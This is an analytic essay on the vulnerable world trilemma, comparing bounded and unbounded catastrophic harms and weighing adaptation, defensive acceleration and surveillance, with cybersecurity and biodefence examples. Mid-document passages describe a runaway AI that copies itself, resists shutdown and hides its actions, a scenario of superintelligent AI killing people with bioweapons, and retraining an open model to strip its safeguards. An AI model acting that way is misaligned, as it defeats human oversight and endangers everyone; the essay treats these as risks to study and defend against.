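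Taleb and colleagues compare ruin to a gambler losing everything and being unable to return to the table. Mathematicians call a state that a process can never leave an absorbing barrier. A gambler who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly be fine. One who takes it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and after 50,000 times the chance is over 99 per cent. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. But this assumes that the risk does not shrink quickly. If each exposure carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. A society might therefore survive a risk of ruin that it can reduce fast enough.

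They also argue that cost-benefit analysis fails because ruin lasts forever, which makes its harm infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But the same reasoning would rule out universal surveillance and world government, since each carries some chance of an irreversible disaster, such as permanent tyranny. It would also rule out leaving the world as it is. To choose between the options, people need finite estimates of how likely each is to end in ruin.

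Taleb and colleagues apply their distinction to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but the harm would be far from global, so they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear energy in small quantities. They classify modified crops as a risk of ruin because the crops breed with wild plants and can't then be separated from them, and because nearly everyone eats them. This second classification is much easier to dispute, since a gene can spread through wild plants without doing much harm to anyone. They would reply that a clean record so far is no evidence against ruin. That is fair, but their reasons for expecting ruin from these crops are mostly general, such as monoculture and limited testing. They make a more convincing case that the crops could spread than that the result could be devastating.

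### Three separate tests

The difficulty with the crops arises because the idea of ruin combines three tests:

1. Does the damage spread without further action by the attacker?
2. Does the damage from one use have a ceiling below the threshold of devastation?
3. Can society recover afterwards?

Whether a harm spreads, how severe it can become and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. Cold viruses spread around the world but can do only limited harm. A large asteroid doesn't spread, but a single impact could kill most of humanity. The Black Death spread and killed a large share of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. The extinction of an island bird is irreversible but does not threaten civilization.

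The ceiling on harm matters most to the trilemma, which is strongest when one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe. Spread matters because a small group can rarely do global damage directly and needs something that multiplies its effort. But spread can also give defenders time to respond. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks partly by how the damage becomes global. An asteroid strike is a "large" risk, because the damage is global before anyone can respond. Nuclear war is a "leverage" risk, because a few people in a chain of command can multiply the damage enormously in one step. An epidemic is a "cascading" risk, because it grows through many moderate steps.

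Cascading risks typically leave the most opportunities to respond, because people can detect the damage while it is still small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list several ways to lose that advantage. People may not recognize the danger, as with a disease that has a long incubation period. The damage may spread too fast for anyone to react, or it may undermine the cooperation that a response requires.

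They write the probability of extinction as *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that it then kills everyone. Bostrom's threshold of devastation is well short of extinction, so the trilemma depends mainly on *c* and *g*. Surveillance and policing mostly reduce *c*, while vaccines, quarantines and other responses reduce *g*.

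### One success or 1,200

A weapon that kills one million people per use would have to succeed about 1,200 times to reach Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, while a self-spreading weapon that can kill that many people would have to succeed only once.

Suppose attackers succeed with each weapon an average of 0.1 times a year for ten years, and successes are independent. Each weapon then succeeds once on average, so the bounded weapon kills an average of one million people. That would be one of the worst atrocities in history, but the chance of 1,200 successes, which would kill about 1.2 billion people, has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. The unbounded weapon has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and so of devastating civilization, and its expected toll is about 760 million deaths.

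The two weapons differ only in how much harm each success does, but a level of protection that might be tolerable against the bounded weapon would be hopeless against the unbounded one. Society would have to cut the rate of successes a hundredfold, to one per thousand years, to bring the ten-year risk from the unbounded weapon down to 1 per cent. The same cut would reduce the bounded weapon's expected toll to 10,000 deaths.

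The example assumes that every successful release devastates the world, so *g* is 100 per cent. If health authorities contained nine releases out of ten, the ten-year risk would fall from 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent. If they contained 99 out of 100, it would fall to 1 per cent. The necessary hundredfold cut therefore need not come from catching attackers, although containing 99 outbreaks in 100 would be extremely difficult against a pathogen chosen because it spreads well.

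### Learning from the first incident

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people usually make technologies safer by deploying early versions, watching what happens and improving them. They cannot safely do this with a technology whose first failure might be catastrophic. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that people tend to prepare for the next disaster after suffering the last one, and that this habit guarantees extinction when the risk is ruin.

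Learning from a first attack can save many lives if the weapon is bounded. Suppose attackers succeed at a rate of 0.1 times a year for a century, unless a first success shocks society into cutting the later rate tenfold. With the bounded weapon, they would succeed ten times on average if society didn't respond and 1.9 times if it did, so learning would save about eight million lives. With the unbounded weapon, learning would come too late because the first success would already have caused the disaster.

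Still, a society can learn something about an unbounded harm before it happens, so it may not be wholly unprepared. Failed attacks reveal what attackers are trying to do. Natural epidemics test hospitals and vaccine production, and laboratory accidents expose weak procedures. These lessons are less complete than those from a successful attack, and governments may ignore them because nothing terrible has happened yet.

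### Six hard cases

Applying the three tests to particular threats gives these results:

| Threat | Spreads by itself? | Ceiling per use | Recovery | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-destroying bomb | Very little | One city and its surroundings | Likely | Bounded |
| Attack on a power grid | Through connected systems | Usually one grid | Likely | Bounded, with exceptions |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | None below devastation for the worst agents | Possible, but perhaps over centuries | Unbounded |
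| Mirror bacteria | Yes, if they become established | None known | Doubtful | Probably unbounded |
| Runaway AI system | Yes, if it can copy itself and resist shutdown | None known | Doubtful | Unbounded if it escapes control |
| Vacuum decay | Yes | None | None | Unbounded |

A bomb releases a fixed amount of energy and then stops. But its size doesn't limit the harm people can cause by reacting badly, for example if a government mistakes a terrorist's bomb for an enemy's first strike and retaliates. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a team there considered the detonation of all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and concluded that some people would most likely survive and might rebuild. A nuclear war could still devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition.

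A blackout can spread from one failed line to the next, but it normally stops at the edge of the connected grid. It also disrupts hospitals, water supplies and payment systems, and the damage gets worse the longer the power is off. Even so, losing one country's grid would be very unlikely to halve world GDP for more than a decade. A flaw in equipment or software that many grids share would be the exception, because an attacker could use it to hit all of them at once.

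An engineered pandemic is the standard example of unbounded harm, but most pathogens could not devastate civilization. Many outbreaks fade out, and many diseases that spread well kill few people. The classification therefore applies to the worst agents that someone might make, and progress in biological defence could change it. Under the recovery test, a harm is not bounded merely because the species could eventually recover. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but nearly everyone now living would have died.

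Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Nobody has made them, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that predators, viruses and immune systems recognize other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules. Most of these checks would work badly, or not at all, against mirror bacteria. The bacteria would have less usable food, so they might grow slowly, but they could still spread if few of them died.

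Some existing antibiotics should still kill mirror bacteria, but antibiotics normally work together with the patient's immune system, which might hardly respond. Cooper and Sweere think an established population would be essentially impossible to remove from the wider environment. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived countless natural variations over three billion years. That reasoning does not apply to mirror bacteria, because they cannot arise naturally from existing life.

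A runaway AI system is harder to classify, because the system itself may keep acting as the attacker. The test is whether the people who released it have to do anything more. The harm is bounded if an AI escapes onto a few servers and engineers shut it down within hours, but it may be unbounded if the AI can copy itself faster than they can remove it. Vermeer argues that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep going without human support. Each requirement is something people can watch for or try to prevent.

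*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI would have no need to hurry, because humans who had lost control would probably never regain it. If so, the loss of control is the point of no return, even if nobody has died yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological extinction from the loss of civilization's capacities and the loss of meaningful human agency. Extinction is irreversible, but people might recover from the other two, especially if they had prepared backups and ways to manage without AI. Recovery from a runaway AI is therefore doubtful but not impossible.

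Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space turns out to be unstable and changes to a state with lower energy. The change would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. Bostrom mentions it among the ways in which a physics experiment might destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, though he notes that a hidden flaw in the calculation is far more likely than an event that improbable. Nothing could stop the decay once it had started, so people would have to prevent anyone from starting it. Even someone who expects affordable defences against most technologies might grant that this threat could require mass surveillance.

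But vacuum decay would justify watching everyone only if nearly anyone could cause it. If it required a particle accelerator many kilometres long, inspectors could watch the few places that had one. The harm would still be unbounded, but the first premise of the trilemma, that small actors can cause it, would be false.

### Many bounded attacks

"Easy nukes", Bostrom's main example, is a bounded harm, since each bomb destroys one city and does not set off others. Bostrom still counts it as a vulnerability because he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Several hundred attacks at a million deaths each would fall short of the 1.2 billion deaths needed to meet one part of his definition, but each bomb might kill more than a million people, and famine and disorder would add to the toll. Losing several hundred major cities could also cut world GDP by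 half for more than a decade, which would meet the other part.

The critics' case for adaptation depends on attacks being infrequent. In the earlier example, attackers succeed about once in ten years, which leaves time to investigate and respond. To reach 1,200 successes in that time, they would have to succeed about every three days, and society would still be identifying the victims of one attack when the next came. A bounded weapon can therefore support the trilemma if attackers can use it faster than society can respond.

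### Attacks on a fragile world

A few bounded attacks could also do unbounded damage if the systems they hit depend heavily on one another. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilization could become vulnerable without inventing a single devastating technology. Harmless or mildly harmful inventions could accumulate until society depended on so many connected systems that a shock might bring them all down. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

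He starts with a system that needs all its parts to work. Small chances of failure add up, just as small chances of attack do. If a system has 50 parts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and losing one of these can affect many farms at once.

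Shared dependencies are hard to see in advance. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim also cites research on firms in several industries that found 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same supplier further up the chain. Each firm has an incentive to protect itself, but not to pay for the losses that its failure would impose on others. Moderate spending on reliability can make matters worse, because when failures are rarer, people have longer to become dependent on a system with a hidden weakness.

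A shortage of car paint is much less serious than the collapse of civilization, though, and the argument that collapse is inevitable depends on several uncertain conditions. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, complexity must build up faster than failures expose it, and failures must either trigger one another or share a common cause. Manheim acknowledges that new technologies could favour robustness and that engineers have already designed computer networks to survive the loss of individual parts. His examples are better evidence that bounded attacks can have surprisingly wide effects than that collapse is inevitable.

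If Manheim is right, the trilemma also overstates what surveillance can achieve, because a society that watched everyone could stop the attackers and still face a high risk of catastrophe. He thinks preventive policing would not reduce the risk from fragility, since a collapse would not require anyone to want one. An attack might start it, but so might a storm or a software error. He thinks global governance and limits on technology could help, and recommends investing in technologies that make society more resilient.

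### Not knowing which kind it is

Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists had to work out whether a nuclear explosion was a bounded harm. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Calculations showed that it would not, and the 1945 test confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about six megatons, with an upper estimate of eight. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom observes that humanity was lucky that scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one.

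Biology has similar uncertainties. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* emphasizes that nobody yet knows how mirror bacteria would behave in laboratories or clinics, and that they would bring opportunities as well as risks. Researchers can't resolve this uncertainty by releasing the bacteria and observing the results.

Taleb and colleagues think people can often tell whether a harm could become global without predicting exactly how it would happen. They would look at how things are connected and whether any barrier would stop the damage. Research on mirror life gives this approach some support. Chemists have studied individual mirror molecules for decades, so scientists could work out much of the danger before anyone could build a whole organism. But the same approach led Taleb and colleagues to classify genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin, on much weaker grounds. Treating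 an unbounded harm as bounded could be fatal the first time, which is a good reason for caution. Yet the harm from false alarms also adds up, especially if the response to each is a ban or permanent surveillance.

### How much of the trilemma survives

Restricting the trilemma to unbounded harms excludes many cases to which people might apply it. Occasional attacks with bounded weapons can be horrific without putting civilization at risk, and society can learn from each one. But the trilemma should still include bounded attacks that come too quickly for any response, or that hit systems too fragile to contain the damage. It therefore covers harms that can reach the scale of devastation before society can stop them, a slightly larger group than unbounded harms.

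Within that group, only some technologies would force a choice between surveillance, policing and high risk. Mirror bacteria are a serious danger, but nobody can make them today, and Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that almost everyone in the field agrees nobody should. If the first groups able to make them were a few advanced laboratories, governments could watch those laboratories without watching everyone else. The same would be true of vacuum decay if it required a huge machine, and of runaway AI while only a few developers could build a capable enough system. An engineered pandemic comes closest to satisfying all the premises, because the harm can spread by itself and many people may become able to cause it. Even then, the trilemma holds only if vaccines, quarantines and other defences cannot contain the outbreak.

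The trilemma's defenders can best reply that nobody can be sure of recognizing such a technology in time. Targeted controls work only for dangers that people have already identified, which is why Bostrom asks what general protection would require. Critics can point out that scientists began warning about mirror life long before anyone could create it. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the next such technology will also come with a long warning.

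## How societies adapt to a dangerous technology

In the trilemma, a weapon becomes cheap, small groups acquire it, and a society that otherwise stays the same must choose between surveillance, policing and a high risk of catastrophe. Critics object that societies adapt, and they think adaptation belongs among the options. People who learn of a danger put up safer buildings, patch software, stockpile medicines and rewrite laws. A capability that would have been disastrous when it first appeared may therefore do much less harm a few years later.

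### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked out much of the theory behind this objection decades before anyone applied it to AI. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* contrasts two ways of seeking safety. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Surveillance and policing are both forms of anticipation. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear and learning to recover from them. His example is a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases.

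Wildavsky prefers resilience mainly because people know so little about the future. Anticipation is the better strategy only if the authority knows what will happen, when, how and how much, and then acts on that knowledge. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he pointed out that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Prevention also uses up resources, so a society that guards against every possible evil has less left to deal with the one that occurs.

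His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) adds that a society that never faces dangers loses the ability to handle new ones, so it should sample the unknown "in small doses". That advice is hard to follow with a weapon that could devastate civilization in one use. Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of the book, says he favoured anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. In the 1979 letter he wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's capacity to respond, and that he would guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Those would surely include an engineered pandemic.

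Short thought Wildavsky's preference for trial and error went too far. Wildavsky had argued that since society gets safer even as new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that scientists discovered many of these hazards by careful monitoring, and that governments made some of the progress possible by anticipating trouble. He also worried that environmental damage might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

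Bostrom's case for surveillance is an attempt to avoid having to meet Wildavsky's conditions. If officials watch everyone, they don't need to predict which weapon someone will invent, but they still need to recognize preparations for an attack. Bostrom accepts that this depends on how visible the preparations are, how long they take, and whether officials can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Surveillance therefore requires some foresight, though less than a ban on a particular drug does.

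### Three places to intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities people develop or how widely they spread. Preparing hospitals for the consequences of an attack counts as adaptation, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not, because it changes the capability. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer world.

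They expect controls on the AI systems themselves to become less effective. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Users can also remove safeguards. Nielsen describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

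Once a capability has spread, it causes wider damage only if someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to more. Bernardi and colleagues look for ways to interrupt each step. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly for the attacker, defence makes it less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

One of their examples is a small group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. State hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without AI. To avoid such attacks, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and operators could search their networks for intruders waiting to strike. To defend the grid, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and warn one another about attacks in progress. If the power failed anyway, hospitals would switch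 to backup power, engineers would restart the grid using a rehearsed plan, and a compensation scheme would spread the losses.

Of the four quantities introduced earlier, avoidance lowers the number of capable people or the share who try (*N* and *p*), defence lowers the success rate (*s*), and remedy lowers the harm per success (*h*). Because these quantities multiply, moderate improvements at each stage can add up to a large reduction in harm. Suppose a country faces 20 attempts a year, half of them succeed, and each success blacks out a city for ten days. That comes to 100 days of blackout a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence cuts the success rate to one in five, and remedy shortens each blackout to two days, the total falls to four days a year.

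Remedy helps most in this example, so adaptation may work less well when the harm cannot be reversed. Engineers can restart a grid, but nobody knows how to remove mirror bacteria from the soil. Societies would have to rely almost entirely on the other two stages to deal with that kind of harm. Avoidance can also turn into surveillance. An operator can check its own network for intruders without monitoring the population, but a government that checked everyone's computers for signs of an attack would be monitoring it. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures to show how the framework helps people think of options, and make no claim about how well the measures would work.

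### Why nobody regulates matches

Fire safety is the most successful example of adaptation. Almost anyone can start a fire, and society responds by protecting buildings. Nielsen puts the cost of fire safety in the United States at more than $300 billion a year, or about 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2014. He notes that many people dislike the fire code but that it provides collective safety, somewhat like childhood vaccination.

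Fire is offense-dominant by the usual definition, because a match costs almost nothing and protection against fire costs hundreds of billions. Yet American cities have survived without monitoring everyone who buys matches. Offense dominance therefore does not establish the trilemma's second premise, that defence cannot contain the technology. Defence can cost far more than attack and still be affordable, because a society is far richer than an arsonist. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed when protection becomes reasonably affordable, which could happen while protection still costs much more than attack.

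A society might be able to protect itself against pandemics in the same way. Nielsen repeats a half-joking observation, which he believes Carl Shulman made first, that biosafety level 3 laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco real estate. Both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot. The comparison suggests that a rich country could make its buildings much safer from airborne disease if it had a strong enough reason.

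Giving societies a reason to adapt is the difficult part. Nielsen imagines that biological disasters might become common or severe enough to do so, but the first severe one could be the catastrophe that the protection was meant to prevent. People have learned about fire, by contrast, from countless fires, nearly all of them small. They also accept a fair amount of compulsion in fire safety. Inspectors can enter buildings, and owners who break the code face penalties. Adaptation on this scale still needs a government with real powers, though far milder ones than the trilemma's first two options require.

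### The adaptation buffer

If the first successful attack could be devastating, defences have to be ready before attackers are. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases her strategy on this requirement in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to release new bioweapons or hack critical infrastructure, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she denies that the only answer is to keep capable models from most people indefinitely.

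Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. If the worry is that a novice could engineer smallpox in a garage, the level of ability that makes this possible stays fixed, so more people can afford it each year and the controls have to reach all of them. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinizing anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

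The gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability gives society time to prepare. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Her examples include stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security.

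The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, a small group can afford $100,000, and the cost falls tenfold every two years, as in the GPT-3 example. The buffer is then six years. If the cost falls tenfold every year, the buffer is only three years. It would end at once if the model were stolen or openly released. Toner mentions that it could also be lost if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

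Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Forecasting has the political advantage of restricting nobody.

Bostrom uses similar reasoning to support differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that protection arrives first or soon afterwards. He notes that the order matters even if every possible technology will eventually be invented. But the strategy would not make sense if every invention were a complete surprise, so he modifies his urn to give the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour. The adaptation buffer needs the same assumption, because people can't use it to prepare for a danger they have not recognized.

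### Many defences or one barrier

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that keeping AI from spreading relies on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work tolerably well because the need for enriched uranium is hard to get around, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. One breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the strategy, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. Resilience spreads defences across society, so no single failure removes them all.

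The objections draw their evidence from computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers gained a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. The response was to improve defenses rather than restrict access to computers. Companies paid people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, automated their testing, and got better at patching. Fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, came later. They could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

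Kapoor and Narayanan admit that these transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. The history shows that a dangerous capability can go from rare to universal without a catastrophe. But the worms did billions of dollars in damage without causing mass deaths, and defenders could study each attack before the next. The history is weaker evidence about weapons whose first use could be so destructive that defenders would have no chance to learn from it.

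*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also puts resilience ahead of control. It calls cheap, fragile and highly destructive technologies "glass cannons", recommends early warning systems and redundant infrastructure, and warns that the alternative is a "Zero-Tolerance State". Its main example is COVID-19. China suppressed information about the outbreak, while private companies in democracies developed the mRNA vaccines. But those companies also benefited from heavy public funding, and millions of people died before most of the world could get a dose. The pandemic therefore shows that a society can adapt quickly and still suffer great losses before it does.

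The AEI essay concedes more to the trilemma than its tone suggests. It grants that liberal societies cannot harden themselves against every conceivable attack, and says that governments must either tolerate higher risk or abandon liberty. A defender of the trilemma could reply that the essay accepts the high-risk option and proposes ways to make it less bad. Adaptation makes the choice false only if it lowers the risk to a level that people would no longer call high.

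Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful that it can. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world that had cured ageing, as the scenario's world has by then, would also have much better protection against disease. He criticizes discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis for often assuming that only a hegemon with universal surveillance could help. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, an approach supporters call defensive acceleration.

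His biological defences work in layers. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to immunity could cut it by another factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He thinks the total reduction would likely be 10- to 20-fold, or perhaps more, and says it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so his claim holds only near the top of his range. After a tenfold cut, each case would still infect more than one other person, and the outbreak would keep growing.

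How widely the layers are installed matters as much as how well they work. Suppose they cut transmission 18-fold where people install them and have no effect elsewhere. To stop a disease in which each case infects 15 others, as with measles, they would have to cover about 99 per cent of the contacts through which it spreads. For a disease in which each case infects two others, 53 per cent would be enough. Partial adoption could therefore stop many natural outbreaks but fail against a pathogen that someone chose for its ability to spread.

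Buterin also expects defenders to win in software security in the long run, because developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it. He acknowledges that most leading security specialists are less optimistic. His defences also require that local authorities control physical security, that the hostile AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and that it does not persuade people they have no need to defend themselves.

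He argues that defences need not be perfect, since a good chance that an attack would even partly fail would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That may be true of attackers with a lot to lose, but it does not help with the apocalyptic residual, whose members would accept great harm to themselves. He also argues that if one power runs all the world's defences, an enemy that takes over that power faces no resistance from anyone else. This second argument applies to all attackers, and it means that widely shared defences would be useful insurance even in a world that had chosen policing.

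### A defence for every weapon

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can ever be complete enough. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants countries to build the ability to halt AI development together. They point out that once dangerous AI has spread to people such as suicide terrorists, threats of retaliation no longer work, and society has to block each weapon directly. An attacker needs only one gap, so the defences must work in every relevant domain. They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to remain much easier to use than to stop, but concede that defensive acceleration may avoid some of the risks.

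The arithmetic supports their argument if the domains are independent. If ten weapons could each devastate civilization and the defence against each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one defence fails. To lower that to 1 per cent, each defence must have about a 99.9 per cent chance of holding.

Supporters of adaptation can question the number ten. Defence needs to be nearly perfect only against weapons that could cause devastation before society can stop them, and there may be few of these. Some defences also cover many weapons at once. Filtered air protects people from pathogens that nobody has identified, and a hospital's generator works whatever caused the blackout. Supporters can add that the other options have to meet a similar standard. Surveillance has to detect preparations for every kind of weapon, and a regime to stop AI from spreading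 has to restrain every developer for as long as the danger lasts.

Shared defences also affect costs. Choussat's claim that defence costs grow exponentially is most plausible if attackers combine weapons. Ten weapons can be paired in 45 ways and combined in more than a thousand, and nobody could afford a separate defence against each combination. But clean air reduces the spread of two viruses as readily as one, and a country that can treat the victims of either outbreak alone needs at most twice that capacity to treat both at once. Costs would grow exponentially only if weapons were much worse in combination and defences could not be shared, and Choussat does not show that either is typical.

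Even if spending grew only in proportion to the number of safety programmes, it could become too high. The United States spent 1.7 per cent of its GDP on fire safety, so ten separate programmes of that size would take 17 per cent, about what the country spent on health care in the same year. A rich country might manage that if it believed its survival was at stake, but poorer countries could not afford it. A pathogen that spreads in one country endangers the rest.

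### Slow institutions and fast discovery

Adaptation also takes time, and AI may shorten the time available. Nielsen has considerable faith that people could rise to new dangers in a world without superintelligence. But he expects superintelligence to uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster, and points out that society-wide defences develop only as fast as institutions can act. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Even when experts understand a risk, they write, a society needs public awareness, capable institutions and international cooperation, among other things, before it can act.

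Suppose a defence takes two years to invent and three to install, and the buffer lasts six years. Society finishes with a year to spare. If AI makes research and the spread of capabilities ten times faster but does not speed up installation, invention takes a fifth of a year and the buffer shrinks to 0.6 years, but installation still takes three. The world is exposed for 2.6 years. If attackers with an unbounded weapon would succeed at a rate of 0.1 times a year, the chance of catastrophe in that gap is 23 per cent.

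Buterin would dispute the assumption about installation. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. This is a good answer if machines have already transformed the physical economy. It is less persuasive for the years before that, when AI might already help attackers design a weapon but installing ventilation still depends on electricians, landlords and planning permission. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail in this period, and she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

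Slow institutions are a problem for the alternatives to adaptation too. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak government capacity for the neglect of resilience in the United States, and think this is why drastic restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose them alone. But a government that cannot stockpile masks may also be unable to run reliable surveillance of its whole population. Adaptation still needs thousands of hospitals, utilities and local authorities to act, whereas a few powerful states could police AI, at least for a while, by controlling a small number of companies and chip factories.

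### When destruction keeps its advantage

The most basic reply, from Bostrom, is that protection against some weapons may never catch up, however far technology advances. He suggests that nuclear explosions may be an example. If no possible technology can make them harmless and people don't forget how to cause them, a world with "easy nukes" would be permanently vulnerable. This reply would stand even if institutions worked quickly.

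Defenders of adaptation can say that nobody knows what the balance between offense and defense will be at the limits of technology, which may be centuries away. They can also say that a society can protect itself without being able to block an attack. Nobody can shield a city from a nuclear bomb today, but the scarcity of uranium prevents most people from getting one. In the framework of Bernardi and colleagues, this is avoidance by limiting access to a key resource.

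Bostrom accepts that measures of this kind help against some weapons, but he thinks none of them works against all weapons. In his "easy nukes" scenario, for example, secrecy and material controls fail. Adaptation can do little against a weapon that is made from common materials and that no defence can stop. The two sides disagree about whether such a weapon exists, and neither can settle the question by argument. Bostrom's hypothesis is true if even one exists, but a government deciding how to spend its money also needs some idea of how likely that is.

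### What adaptation would have to achieve

Adaptation is mainly an objection to the trilemma's second premise, that defence cannot contain the technology. Avoidance, one form of adaptation, is also an objection to the fourth, that only surveillance or policing can stop people from using the technology. Adaptation is not an objection to the other two premises, which Toner grants, and Nielsen thinks it very likely that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin.

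Against bounded weapons, adaptation only has to reduce the harm faster than attackers can repeat it. Against an unbounded weapon, the standard is much higher. In the earlier example, where attackers would succeed about once in ten years, society needed a hundredfold reduction to bring the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent. The three stages could achieve this together if avoidance cut attempts fourfold, defence cut the success rate fivefold, and health authorities contained four out of five outbreaks. Each is easier to imagine than a single measure that stops 99 attacks in 100, but together they are enough only if the same clever attacker does not defeat all three.

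The defences must also be in place when the buffer ends, and must keep working as the weapon improves. If they are late, avoiding the risk means keeping the capability from spreading for longer. Toner's limited delays might cover a gap of a year or two. But if the defences never caught up, somebody would have to hold the capability back indefinitely, which is the policing that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary.

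## Whether adaptation is keeping pace in cybersecurity and biology

Adaptation protects a society only if its defences are ready before the attackers are. Cybersecurity and biology are the fields where people can come closest to measuring how ready each side is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours offense in both. In biology, a pathogen can spread while researchers are still looking for a cure. In computing, the operators of power grids and water systems can take years to repair known flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states must keep the most dangerous AI systems away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and requiring safeguards against misuse.

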